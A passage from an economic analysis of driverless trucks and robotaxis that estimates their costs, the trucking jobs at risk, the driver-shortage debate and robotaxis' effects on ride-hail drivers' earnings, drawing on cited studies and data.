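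But the carrier may have to pay for the self-driving hardware, labour at the transfer hubs, and extra empty miles when the truck waits for or travels to its next load. The table combines these for a 1,000-mile haul. The first row uses the figures above, and the others rest on illustrative assumptions. The table leaves out fuel because both trucks need it.

| Cost per mile | Human driver | Driverless truck |
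|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits, or Aurora's subscription | $1.00 | $0.85 |
| Owning and insuring the truck, at $30,000 a year | $0.28 | $0.15 |
| Self-driving hardware, at $50,000 over a million miles | – | $0.05 |
| Handover at both ends, at two extra hours of labour for $70 | – | $0.07 |
| 5% more miles, all empty, at $1.50 each | – | $0.08 |
| Total | $1.28 | $1.20 |

The saving is 8 cents a mile, about half the difference between the headline prices. This assumes Aurora charges 85 cents a mile, the bottom of its range, and the saving would disappear at 93 cents. The table omits remote support because the subscription probably includes it.

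The handover costs $70 however far the truck goes, which comes to 29 cents a mile on the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston. On that route, a driverless truck would cost 14 cents a mile more than one with a human driver. It would break even at around 450 miles, unless it could skip the handover by driving straight into the customer's yard. These numbers are consistent with the expectation that the technology will affect long-haul drivers first.

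Aurora would also collect most of the money that now goes to drivers. Its subscription for a truck that runs 200,000 miles a year costs $170,000, compared with about $200,000 for human drivers to cover the same distance. Competition between developers could push the price down, but current prices leave little savings for shippers or consumers.

Taxis offer a much larger saving. If a taxi driver earns the median wage of $20.24 an hour and covers 15 miles in that time, half of them with a passenger, the driver alone costs $2.70 per passenger mile. Baidu's robotaxi costs about $37,000 to build, or 19 cents a mile if it lasts 200,000 miles. Waymo's cars had nobody aboard for 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. If Baidu's car ran empty for 47.9% of its miles, it would cost 36 cents per passenger mile.

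Operators also pay for depots, cleaning, insurance, software and remote staff. The remote staff spend little time actively helping. Waymo's staff assisted its cars about four times per 100 rides. If each case took five minutes, they would spend 20 minutes helping over about 28 hours of driving with passengers, although Waymo also pays them while they wait.

### What sets the pace

Production is the tightest limit on driverless trucks. Roush plans to produce 1,000 a year. Each year's output would do the work of about 2,000 drivers, less than 1% of the 241,200 annual openings for heavy-truck drivers in the federal projections. Doing 4% of heavy-truck drivers' work would take about 40,000 trucks. Aurora foresees "tens of thousands" in the near future, and whether it can increase production that much matters more for drivers than whether it ends 2026 with 150 trucks or 200.

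Aurora will need more money from investors to add trucks unless its losses shrink quickly. It lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million. Its operations used $225 million in cash, and it had nearly $1.2 billion left, enough for a little over five quarters at that rate. It doesn't expect to generate more cash than it spends until 2028, according to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles, Eyes 200 Trucks*.

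**Routes and weather** also limit expansion. Aurora's trucks can now drive at night and in fog, but all their routes are in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, where winters are mild. A fault can also stop a whole fleet, because every vehicle runs the same software, whereas a bad human driver takes only one vehicle off the road. When Waymo paused freeway driving, it did so for all its cars.

**Insurance and liability** are harder to assess. Aurora reports no collisions caused by its system, but 440,000 miles is too few to establish much. Fong notes that trucking accidents kill over 5,000 Americans a year. If every heavy-truck driver covered 108,000 miles a year, there would be one death per 44 million miles. Many drivers work locally and cover less, so the actual death rate per mile is higher, but an average human driver would still very probably go 440,000 miles without a fatal crash.

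Insurers have little evidence for pricing coverage for driverless trucks, and the possible losses are very large. C.H. Robinson, a company that matches shippers with carriers, recently lost a $604 million lawsuit, and the Supreme Court has decided that such brokers can be liable for accidents involving the carriers they book. This liability could make brokers wary of driverless trucks. It could also help driverless trucks if they build a better safety record than the small carriers they compete with.

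Federal rules have become less of an obstacle to driverless trucks. When a truck breaks down on a highway, the driver must normally place warning triangles behind it, which is impossible with no one on board. The Department of Transportation recently allowed driverless trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that state laws still differ on whether a human must be on board, that California issued its first permits to test self-driving trucks in August 2026, and that the Teamsters union is suing the state over its rules.

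A new shortage of drivers is also giving carriers a reason to adopt driverless trucks. Fong attributes the shortage to a federal crackdown on commercial licences for foreign nationals and stricter English requirements. Wages have risen as a result, and each extra cent a mile in drivers' pay adds a cent to a driverless truck's saving of only about 8 cents a mile.

### Earlier forecasts

Companies have a poor record of predicting when driverless vehicles will come into use. In 2019 Elon Musk forecast that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Starsky Robotics ran a truck with nobody inside on a Florida highway, also in 2019, and closed in 2020. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects".

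Drivers who discounted the forecasts of 2019 were right to do so, but Aurora's more recent dates have slipped by weeks or months rather than years. Aurora (2022) planned to launch its trucking service by the end of 2024 and did so four months late. It planned to start running its second-generation trucks without observers in the second quarter of 2026 and started in July.

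## How many trucking jobs are at risk, and what would the remaining ones pay?

Estimates of how many American trucking jobs driverless trucks could eliminate run from under 300,000 to more than two million. The high figure counts everyone who drives a heavy truck, including people who haul stone to a paving site or make six deliveries a day in one city. The low figure counts only drivers who spend most of their time on highways, carry ordinary freight and work for companies large enough to buy driverless trucks. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about which freight counts as long-haul and whether people will still do the local driving. Weather also affects how many jobs are at risk, because a truck that can't run in snow can't replace a driver in Minnesota all year.

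### The transfer-hub model

The lower estimates mostly assume that driverless trucks will work from transfer hubs. After interviewing engineers, trucking companies and drivers, Viscelli (2018) described this system in *Driverless?*. A local driver would leave a loaded trailer at a hub beside an interstate exit, where a worker would check a driverless tractor and watch it couple to the trailer. The local driver could then take a trailer that had just arrived from elsewhere instead of leaving empty. The gain would be greatest on trips of 500 to 1,000 miles, many of which a human can't finish without stopping overnight.

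Viscelli considered five other arrangements. In one, staff in a control centre would steer the truck through local streets. In another, the driver would sleep in the cab while the truck drove itself down the highway. Viscelli preferred a third, in which a human driver would lead a line of driverless trucks and deal with bad weather and breakdowns. There would be fewer long-haul jobs, but they would require more skill and probably pay better. Silicon Valley developers showed little interest in this arrangement and were mostly planning for hubs.

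*Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (2023) also called transfer hubs the most likely model, citing some of the major developers, and reported savings of 27% to 40% in a modelled network in the US Southeast. At Aurora's announced prices, a carrier would save much less, roughly 6% on a 1,000-mile haul, excluding fuel.

### Where the figure of 294,000 comes from

No official source counts drivers by the kind of freight they haul, so Viscelli estimated their numbers from company revenue. The 86 largest carriers of general freight in standard box trailers took in $30.5 billion from that business. Carriers that hauled only this freight earned about $174,000 per driver, and dividing $30.5 billion by that figure gives 175,000 drivers. The same method gives 36,000 for refrigerated freight. These 211,000 drivers do truckload work, taking a full trailer straight from one customer to another.

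The other 83,000 haul trailers between their own company's terminals. About 51,000 of them work for "less-than-truckload" firms, which combine several customers' shipments in one trailer, and 32,000 work for the parcel companies UPS and FedEx. Viscelli got the 51,000 figure by assuming that 40% of less-than-truckload drivers run between terminals and the rest work locally. The share ranged from 20% to 45% across firms, but using either extreme only changes the total to about 268,000 or 300,000.

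Viscelli's count of jobs at risk leaves out small carriers because they would struggle to pay for driverless trucks. But they haul the same freight on the same roads as large carriers, so if a large competitor cuts its rates, they will have to match it or lose the work. Viscelli expected them to cut drivers' pay.

Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues (2023) estimated in *When Is High Turnover Cheaper?* that companies of all sizes employed about 313,000 drivers in general long-distance truckload work in 2022. Adding Viscelli's 83,000 gives 396,000, which is consistent with the upper limit of 400,000 that Gittleman and Monaco calculated from a 2002 survey of how owners used their trucks. Driverless trucks would therefore compete for the work of about 400,000 drivers, roughly 300,000 of whom work for a company that might replace them.

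### What the replacement jobs might pay

Viscelli predicted that online shopping and cheaper freight would create local jobs, including at least 100,000 moving trailers to and from hubs, and that the total number of driving jobs might even rise. Viscelli was concerned about truckers' pay rather than mass unemployment. The figures below are Viscelli's and come mostly from surveys between 2014 and 2017.

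| Job | Average annual pay | Viscelli's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less-than-truckload, between terminals | $69,208 | Up to 51,000 jobs lost |
| Parcel, between terminals | $59,660 | Up to 32,000 lost |
| Truckload, refrigerated | $53,690 | 36,000 lost |
| Truckload, standard trailer | $46,641 | 175,000 lost |
| Local pickup and delivery | $35,610 | Strong growth |
| Port driving, employees | $35,000 | Uncertain, but a model for hub jobs |
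| Port driving, contractors | $28,783 | Uncertain, but a model for hub jobs |

The table includes port drivers because Viscelli expected hub work to resemble theirs. They move containers short distances, so an old, cheap truck will do and almost anyone with a licence can enter the business. More than 80% work as independent contractors, though most of those probably should legally be employees. Contractors wait at terminal gates without pay and cover their own truck costs. Viscelli expected hub drivers to get loads through an app, and competing for each trip could push their pay down further.

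The claim that new jobs would pay about half as much is true only for the best-paid drivers. A driver who moves from a less-than-truckload terminal to local delivery keeps 51% of their pay. A driver who leaves standard truckload work, by far the largest group, keeps 76%.

The comparison also depends on hours worked. Many long-haul drivers work 80 hours a week or more, according to Viscelli. At 80 hours a week for 50 weeks, a truckload driver's $46,641 a year comes to less than $12 an hour, while a delivery driver on a 40-hour week makes nearly $18. Port employees, at 59 hours a week, make about $12. A truckload driver who moved to local delivery would lose about $11,000 a year but could earn more per hour and would sleep at home. The lower annual income would still make it harder to pay a mortgage, but the loss is smaller than half of a union wage.

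Even union drivers could avoid the largest pay cuts if they stayed with the same kind of employer. Local drivers at less-than-truckload firms earned about $9,600 a year (around 14%) less than those who drove between terminals. Drivers' pay would halve if they had to leave for a delivery contractor. The right to transfer to local work within the company would be worth more than $20,000 a year to a driver who would otherwise have to make that move.

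### How much driving the weather leaves

Viscelli's count assumes that driverless trucks will eventually run on highways across the country. In a 2022 study covered by Axios (*Automation could send long-haul truckers driving into the sunset*), Mohan and Vaishnav examined how much work these trucks could take over if they ran only in some places or seasons.

Mohan and Vaishnav used nearly 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles, all from 2017, in the Commodity Flow Survey, a government sample of shipments. They estimated the routes with Google Maps, counting stretches with speeds of at least 50 miles an hour as highway driving and slower ones as local driving. They then converted the distances into hours of drivers' time and weighted the sample to represent the whole country. Each row of this table adds to the one above.

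| Where driverless trucks run | Share of long-haul drivers' hours affected |
|---|---|
| Southern states only | 10% |
| Plus the rest of the country, April to September | Over half |
| Plus all trips over 500 miles, in any season | A further 33 percentage points |
| All highway driving | 94% |

Other researchers put the number of long-haul drivers at 300,000 to 550,000, so the number of jobs at risk ranges from 30,000 to more than 500,000. Weather and geography account for most of that range. The work left for drivers in the second row would also be hard to turn into jobs, because carriers in the North would need drivers from October to March but few in summer, and not many people can live on half a year's trucking.

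The 94% figure overstates the highway share of drivers' work because Mohan and Vaishnav counted the ten-hour overnight rest as highway time and left out loading, inspections and waiting. For example, on a 780-mile haul with 13 hours of highway driving and two hours of local driving, their method gives a highway share of 23 hours out of 25, or 92%. Without the rest break, the share is 13 out of 15, or 87%. If the driver also spends five hours on inspections and at warehouses, it falls to 13 out of 20, or 65%.

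Even if people keep more of the hours, these estimates suggest that local work wouldn't make up for the loss. Mohan and Vaishnav calculated that if cheaper trucking raised freight demand by 50%, the extra local driving would offset only about 5 percentage points of the 94%. On the 780-mile haul, people would keep 35% of the hours, and 50% more freight would raise that to 53% of the original total. Viscelli similarly estimated 100,000 or more hub jobs against 294,000 jobs lost. Viscelli's overall forecast is more optimistic because it adds growth in home delivery, most of which would probably happen even without driverless trucks.

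Earnings could fall further than hours, because carriers mostly pay long-haul drivers by the mile. At 60 cents a mile, for example, a driver would earn $330 for ten hours on the highway at 55 miles an hour, but $96 for a day of four 40-mile trips to a hub, spent largely in traffic and at warehouse gates. Hub operators would have to pay by the hour or the load to attract anyone, and the new pay might not match the old income. The jobs would also be near cities, while about 40% of older truckers come from rural areas. Mohan and Vaishnav found that the handful of drivers they interviewed were reluctant to switch, but the group was too small to represent the trade.

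### Which assumptions have held up

Driverless trucks started in the South, as both studies expected, which corresponds to the first row of the table. So far they do very little of the work that row covers. If there are 400,000 long-haul drivers, 10% of their work is equivalent to 40,000 jobs, about a hundred times as many as Aurora's planned fleet for the end of 2026 could replace.

Viscelli's timing has also been good. The fastest schedule Viscelli considered realistic had a few carriers starting hub-to-hub service in the Southwest between 2021 and 2025, and Aurora began in May 2025. The next stage was several thousand trucks by 2028. If Roush builds 1,000 a year, Aurora would have about 2,000 by autumn 2028, so other developers would have to supply the rest. Viscelli expected no significant effect on jobs before 2028, and none has appeared so far.

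The weakest assumption seems to be that people will keep the local driving for decades. The vast majority of experts Viscelli spoke to in 2018 thought so, but robotaxis now operate commercially on city streets. A heavy truck is harder to manoeuvre than a car and does more damage when it crashes, but many warehouses are only a few miles from an interstate, on wide industrial roads with few pedestrians. Viscelli thought the most jobs would be lost in a separate scenario, where trucks drive themselves all the way between such buildings. That would also remove much of the need for hub drivers, so the pay in those jobs would affect few workers.

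The pay forecast itself is untested, because there are still too few hub drivers to say anything about their wages.

### Are there vacancies for driverless trucks to fill?

Companies that develop driverless trucks say the trucks will take jobs nobody wants. Torc, one of these companies, cites turnover above 70%, an ageing workforce and a possible shortage of 160,000 drivers by 2030. It expects today's long-haul drivers to move to local routes that get them home at night. If carriers can't find enough drivers, they could use driverless trucks without displacing anyone.

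The shortage figure comes from the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies. According to Talking Logistics' *Truck Driver Shortage* (2019), the group once expected a shortage of 174,000 drivers by 2026. It later forecast 160,000 by 2028, and then 160,000 by 2030. Lockridge's *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage* (2019) reports that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents many self-employed truckers, says the industry lacks decent pay and treatment rather than drivers.

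Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco tested the claim of a driver shortage in a Bureau of Labor Statistics journal in 2019. They found that the market for truckers "appears to work as well as any other blue-collar labor market". It was often tight, but people entered and left the occupation in response to pay, as they do in other occupations. The American Trucking Associations replied that its claim had only ever been about long-haul truckload carriers, so evidence on truckers as a whole did not address it.

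Burks and colleagues took up that objection in 2023. To an economist, a shortage means that pay is too low to attract enough workers. It can last if a law caps wages or if training takes years. Neither applies to trucking, where a licence course takes six or seven weeks and cost $6,000 at a Minnesota community college, so a shortage should end within months once pay rises. A persistent shortage should also raise truckers' pay relative to similar jobs, but hourly earnings have been higher in house-building than in long-distance trucking since about 2000, though the difference briefly almost disappeared around 2011–12. The comparison is imperfect because the earnings data include dispatchers and other staff as well as drivers.

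Long-haul truckload carriers have very high turnover. In Viscelli's figures, it was 95% a year at large truckload carriers and 7% at less-than-truckload firms. Of more than 5,000 drivers hired by one large truckload carrier, half had left within 28 weeks. Burks and colleagues argue that carriers accept this because customers choose the cheapest carrier, and training new drivers often costs less than keeping the ones they have. To keep them, carriers would have to pay enough to make up for weeks away from home, or send trucks out of their way to get drivers home more often.

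Carriers do have vacancies that they can't fill at the current wage. A driverless truck can fill one without putting anyone out of work, but it also removes a reason for the carrier to raise pay. Drivers then miss out on a raise, a loss that is hard to measure and easy for the industry to leave out.

### The licence restrictions of 2025 and 2026

Since Burks and colleagues wrote, the federal government has reduced the supply of drivers. Rogelberg reported that inspectors had taken more than 33,000 commercial drivers out of service since April 2025 for failing English or road-sign checks (*The Trump administration has removed 33,000 truck drivers from roads*, 2026). Some may be driving again, because an out-of-service order lasts only until the driver resolves the violation. The government also says that 30,000 licences have been cancelled because states issued them illegally (Associated Press,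 *White House wants veterans to replace immigrant truckers who lost their licenses*, 2026).

A rule that took effect in March 2026 goes much further. It covers non-domiciled commercial licences, which states issue to foreign nationals without permanent residence. *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), from the federal truck-safety regulator FMCSA, limits them to holders of three types of work or investor visa. The regulator estimates that the number of licence holders will fall from 200,000 to 6,000 over a few years, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA issues new rule addressing non-domiciled CDLs* (2026). Refugees and asylum seekers lose eligibility, as do people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation. One of them, Jorge Rivera Lujan, arrived at age two and has driven trucks for 11 years. He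 is suing, but an appeals court refused in May to suspend the rule during the case, Land Line reported.

If the rule stands, it will remove 194,000 licence holders. Some of them drive buses or don't use their licence, so the effect on trucking will be smaller. Replacing all 194,000 would take 97,000 driverless trucks, at two drivers per truck. Developers would need many years to build that many, and almost a century at 1,000 trucks a year.

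This makes the industry's argument stronger than it was in 2019. There are fewer drivers, and for the next few years driverless trucks are more likely to replace missing drivers than working ones. But the market has responded much as Burks and Monaco would have expected. Rogelberg reported that spot rates, the prices for one-off loads, reached $3.77 a mile in early December 2026, up 37% in a year, although expensive diesel accounts for part of the increase. The Department of Transportation now puts average driver pay at $70,000, compared with the $59,710 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for 2025. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but higher pay should attract people who left the trade, and the government is also recruiting veterans.

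### When attrition is enough

The more drivers leave the occupation each year, the more layoffs carriers can avoid by hiring less. Turnover overstates these departures because most drivers who quit one carrier go to work for another. Excluding openings due to growth, the federal projections for 2022–32 imply that about 232,000 heavy-truck drivers, or 10.6%, leave the occupation each year.

The table assumes that each driverless truck does the work of two drivers and that total freight stays the same. The last column applies the 10.6% rate to Viscelli's 294,000 exposed jobs, which gives about 31,000 exits a year.

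| Driverless trucks | Drivers' jobs replaced | Share of one year's exits, all heavy-truck drivers | Time for that many drivers to leave the exposed jobs, at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1% | About 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 9% | About 8 months |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 86% | About 6½ years |

A fleet of 1,000 driverless trucks would be too small to show up in national data. If 10,000 were added in a single year, carriers could still avoid layoffs by hiring about 20,000 fewer people, so the people harmed would be those hoping to become drivers. Most would take a warehouse or delivery job without knowing that automation had affected them, because they would see only that the truckload carriers that train beginners had stopped advertising. Those carriers are also where most drivers get the experience that better trucking employers ask for, so the newcomers would lose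 a career path as well as a first job.

The number of drivers laid off in a rollout of 100,000 automated trucks would depend on its speed. Spread evenly over ten years, the rollout would remove 20,000 jobs a year. Drivers leaving on their own would cover those cuts for six years, but fewer leave as the workforce shrinks, so carriers would have to lay off about 19,000 people in the last four, less than a tenth of the 200,000 jobs lost. A five-year rollout would remove the same number of jobs, but layoffs would begin immediately and reach about 87,000, more than two-fifths of the total.

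Drivers leave the two kinds of exposed job at different rates, so a single exit rate is misleading. Beginners leave truckload work so quickly that a carrier could cut its workforce fast by not replacing them. Less-than-truckload drivers tend to stay. If 7% of the 83,000 drivers who run between terminals leave each year, that is about 5,800 people. Introducing 10,000 automated trucks on those routes at once would displace more drivers than would leave in three years. Some would retire early, since the median age at these firms is 49, and union contracts could slow the change. The other displaced drivers would be in their forties and fifties and stand to lose the highest pay in the table.

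## What has happened to ride-hail drivers where robotaxis operate?

By the end of 2025, ride-hail drivers in most US cities with robotaxis were completing fewer trips per hour than a year earlier. In Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, they were also earning less per hour. Most of these declines were a few per cent. Evidence from 2026 is mixed, with drivers' quarterly earnings up over two years in San Francisco but Los Angeles drivers working and earning less. Nobody has shown how much robotaxis contributed to these changes, although Waymo now takes about 15% of ride-hail spending in its biggest markets.

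### How a driver loses income without losing a job

Longer waits between passengers cut a driver's net pay by a larger percentage than they cut trips, because costs hardly change if the driver keeps circling. Suppose a driver completes two trips an hour at $12.50 each and spends $8 an hour on fuel, insurance and wear on the car, which leaves $17. If robotaxis take 15% of the trips, the driver completes 1.7 an hour and collects $21.25. After the same $8 in costs, the driver keeps $13.25, which is 22% less.

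Drivers can also lose bonuses. Uber and Lyft pay these to get more drivers on the road, and have little reason to offer them when drivers are already sitting idle. Drivers who earn less can work longer hours, switch to delivering food, drive only on the busiest evenings, or quit.

### Why entry and exit pull earnings back

How far hourly pay falls depends on how many drivers leave. Almost anyone with a suitable car can start driving for an app, and anyone can stop, so in theory people join when driving pays better than their other options and quit when it pays worse. In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) studied this process after a law raised pay.

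Since January 2024, Seattle has required delivery apps to pay couriers at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 if that is more. An and colleagues followed individual couriers from August 2023 to July 2024 and compared those who had mostly worked in Seattle with those who had worked elsewhere in Washington State. Average base pay per delivery in Seattle rose from $5.37 to $12.52, but smaller tips offset more than a third of the gain. From the second month, the busiest couriers also got fewer deliveries, and the law's effect on their monthly earnings fell to zero. Their unpaid waits between deliveries roughly doubled, to 12 or 13 minutes.

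Customers ordering less could explain part of this. But newcomers' share of deliveries grew even as the total shrank, so An and colleagues think free entry played an important part. They also cite a study of Uber by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, in which higher pay per trip drew in more drivers until hourly earnings fell back to their earlier level. That study is relevant here because it covers passenger trips, while Seattle's law covered only deliveries.

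Robotaxis should set off the same process in reverse. A driver's hourly earnings are

*p* × *T* ÷ *H* − *c*

where *p* is pay per trip, *T* is the number of trips in the city, *H* is the total hours drivers work and *c* is the hourly cost of running a car. If drivers could earn *w* an hour elsewhere, they will come and go until driving also pays *w*, which happens when *H* = *pT* ÷ (*w* + *c*).

In a hypothetical city with 100,000 trips a week, the pay and costs above, and other work worth $17 an hour, drivers work 50,000 hours a week. If robotaxis take 15,000 of the trips, drivers' hourly earnings first drop to $13.25. Drivers then work less or quit until their total hours have fallen by 7,500. At that point hourly earnings are back to $17, even though drivers have lost 15% of their work.

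An unchanged hourly wage is therefore weak evidence that drivers are unharmed. A student who drove on Fridays may lose very little by stopping. But someone who took up driving because no employer would fit shifts around childcare may have no other work that pays $17 an hour, and will probably keep driving for less. Debt also makes drivers slower to leave. As Quartz points out, ride-hail drivers hold car loans and insurance policies, much as taxi drivers once held expensive medallions.

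Many people who work through ride-hail and delivery apps could leave easily. About 1.6 million people completed at least one ride or delivery in California in a single year, according to a study by the consultancy BRG (2025) that an app-industry campaign published. Nearly 70% of them worked fewer than five hours a week. The 7% who worked 20 or more, about 112,000 people, have the most income to lose. Both counts include food and grocery couriers, so they overstate the number of ride-hail drivers.

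### The earnings data

Most of the evidence on drivers' pay comes from Gridwise, whose app drivers use to track their trips and earnings across platforms. Its database covers over 800 million trips and $8.5 billion in driver earnings. The table lists its findings in order, and the first row comes from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, an article on a website for drivers. The next two rows come from a press release by Gridwise Analytics (2026), the two-year figures from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, and the last row from Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026).

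| Period | Measure | Cities with robotaxis | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | +1.0% |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Trips per hour | −5.32% across five cities; Los Angeles nearly −10% | −2.56% |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Hourly pay before expenses | Down in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco | About +2% |
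| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Platform's fee as a share of the fare | −17.6% across five cities | +6.9% |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Bonus per trip | +186% across five cities | +41% |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Driver's quarterly earnings | San Francisco +16% | – |
| Since Waymo's arrival, reported October 2026 | Time worked and total pay | Both down in Los Angeles | – |

The fifth city is Atlanta, which Waymo entered in June 2025.

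The first comparison fits the theory in Los Angeles, where drivers spent 8.6% less of their time with a passenger and incentive pay per trip fell by more than 64%, compared with 47.1% nationally. It fits poorly in Austin, where hourly pay fell by 5.3% even though drivers spent slightly more of their time with passengers. Waymo had only 100 cars in Austin, so something else probably lowered pay.

Veteran Austin drivers told The Rideshare Guy that they had lost 30% to 40% of their income in a year and that Waymo's arrival was the turning point. Data are a better measure of pay than drivers' perceptions, although the website argues that the perceptions matter more. The drivers' accounts and the data could both be right, because people who work long hours in the few districts with robotaxis can lose much of their income without the loss being visible in a city average.

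In late 2025, trips per hour fell by 2.76 percentage points more in robotaxi cities than in the country as a whole. A driver who works 40 hours a week and completes two trips an hour would lose about 2.2 trips a week, worth roughly $28 at $12.50 each. Quartz reported that pay per trip rose in most of these cities over the same period, but hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco, which can happen when drivers complete fewer trips per hour.

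### Why San Francisco and Los Angeles differ

Drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16% in San Francisco, the most surprising figure in the series because the city has had more robotaxis for longer than almost anywhere. Lower platform fees explain part of the rise. The median fee per trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64, while the median fare stayed at $16.95. The fee rate fell by 46.3% in San Francisco but only 3.3% in Los Angeles, so Los Angeles drivers benefited little from lower fees.

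Robotaxis may even have caused the San Francisco fee cut. If Uber and Lyft have to hold fares down to compete with Waymo, but also keep enough drivers on the road for short waits, they have to take a smaller share themselves. Drivers would benefit from this competition, at least while the companies are willing to pay for it. Average bonuses across the five cities, which rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, are consistent with this explanation. Other incentives fell by much less, from $0.41 to $0.18.

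Quarterly earnings also depend on hours, so a driver who works 20% longer for slightly less per hour earns more per quarter. The average can rise, too, when casual drivers quit and committed ones remain. Gridwise's earlier reports showed hourly pay in San Francisco falling through 2025, so either pay recovered quickly in 2026 or some of the 16% rise reflects longer hours or a different mix of drivers. In Los Angeles, drivers had less work and lower total pay, as the free-entry model predicts, but a weak local market could have the same effect.

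Gridwise acknowledges that its latest analysis "can't separate the effect of AV service from other market factors". The analysis compares a handful of cities with the nation, and Waymo didn't choose those cities at random. Earnings were falling elsewhere too. Gig workers earned less in 12 of 15 large metropolitan areas in 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, and at least seven of those 12 must be outside Gridwise's group of robotaxi cities.

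Higher fares are another possible cause of drivers' longer waits. Gridwise reported that Uber's median price rose 10.3% nationally in the year to spring 2026, to $18.01. Some passengers will have responded by riding less, which would have made drivers wait longer with or without robotaxis nearby.

### How much of the market Waymo has taken

The research company YipitData, which analyses receipts and card payments, estimates that Waymo took 15% of ride-hail bookings by value in both San Francisco and Los Angeles in June 2026, and 16% in Phoenix (reported by Darth Sahara, 2026, in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). In earlier months the shares had reached 16%, 17% and 19%.

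A year earlier, YipitData had put Waymo's share in San Francisco at 27%, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). The share is very unlikely to have nearly halved, because Waymo's California rides grew by 50% in the year to September 2026. More likely, the 27% covered only the area where Waymo then operated, and the later figure covers a larger area.

Waymo took most of its early market share in San Francisco from Uber. Its share of the city's ride-hail spending rose from around 1% two years after its 2021 launch to above 14% in early January 2025, according to card data in Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025). Uber's share fell from 63% at the end of 2023 to less than 55%, and Lyft's fell from 35% to 31%.

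Robotaxis make up less than 0.5% of Uber's trips, according to an August 2026 edition of The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. But that figure excludes trips booked through Waymo's own app, and it covers all of Uber's markets, most of which have no robotaxis.

Waymo's 15% share means drivers have lost 15% of their trips only if every Waymo passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber or Lyft. If half would have taken the bus, driven or stayed at home, drivers have lost about 8%.

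### Do robotaxis create extra rides?

The best evidence that robotaxis can increase work for human drivers comes from a large ride-hailing platform in Asia. In *Beyond Automation*, Shen, Liang and colleagues studied customers who had agreed to take either a robotaxi or an ordinary car. The platform sent whichever was available, so chance largely decided who got a robotaxi. Customers who rode in one went on to take 23.2% more rides a week. They also took 10.2% more rides from requests that didn't include robotaxis, which meant more work for the platform's human drivers.

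Some of those rides would otherwise have gone to drivers on other apps. Customers who used several apps shifted towards this platform where it had robotaxis and away from it where it didn't. Customers who used only this app also rode more, which suggests that some of the demand was new. But the platform offered both robotaxis and human drivers, so it could send customers who wanted a robotaxi to a human driver instead. Waymo customers in San Francisco and Los Angeles, by contrast, use a separate app that has no human drivers.

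American data are weaker. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 regular Uber customers who started using Waymo in late 2025 with 9,493 in the same cities who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, total rides per person rose from 22.8 to 25.3 among the Waymo users and fell from 12.9 to 11.4 among the others. Uber trips fell by about the same percentage in both groups, 13.8% and 13.2%.

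People who tried Waymo didn't drop Uber any faster than those who hadn't, which seems encouraging for drivers, but the comparison may miss trips they lost to Waymo. The 268 people who tried Waymo chose to do so and were unusually heavy users, perhaps because they had just sold a car or moved downtown, so their Uber trips might have grown without Waymo. Researchers who select established customers should also expect some decline in both groups, because some customers always lose the habit.

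### What companies and drivers claim

Uber has made the starkest claim about job losses. Its policy chief, Javi Correoso, told a Washington, DC council roundtable that one driverless car displaces roughly four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. Uber was arguing for a rule that would require robotaxi services to use human drivers as well, which would help Uber because it already has drivers, and would hurt Waymo.

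One robotaxi could plausibly replace four typical part-time drivers. Uber drivers in electric cars average 38 trips a week, so a robotaxi would have to complete about 22 trips a day to match four of them. It can probably do that, since it has no driver who needs to rest. In Austin, Waymo's first 100 cars were completing more trips a day than 99% of the city's drivers, according to the newsletter The Road to Autonomy. But someone who drives 40 hours a week at two trips an hour completes 80 trips, so a robotaxi would replace only two such drivers, and fewer if some of its passengers would not otherwise have hailed a driver.

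Uber has agreed to deploy at least 20,000 robotaxis over six years with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro, and expects to launch in the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2027 (Gil, 2026, *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*). By Correoso's ratio of four drivers per robotaxi, 20,000 cars would displace 80,000 drivers.

Keeping human drivers on the same app as robotaxis might not protect their pay. A working paper by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that if ride-hail companies manage the transition to robotaxis badly, drivers' income can fall and passengers can get worse service.

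Drivers in Atlanta have reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived, according to the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union. The union wants the city to keep robotaxis out of the airport and charge them up to $1 a ride, with the money going to help drivers change jobs. It has an interest in limiting a competitor, and it admits that it has no hard data, only complaints and screenshots of earnings that drivers share in a group chat (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). Atlanta wasn't one of the three cities where Gridwise found lower hourly pay in late 2025, though Waymo had been there for only a few months.

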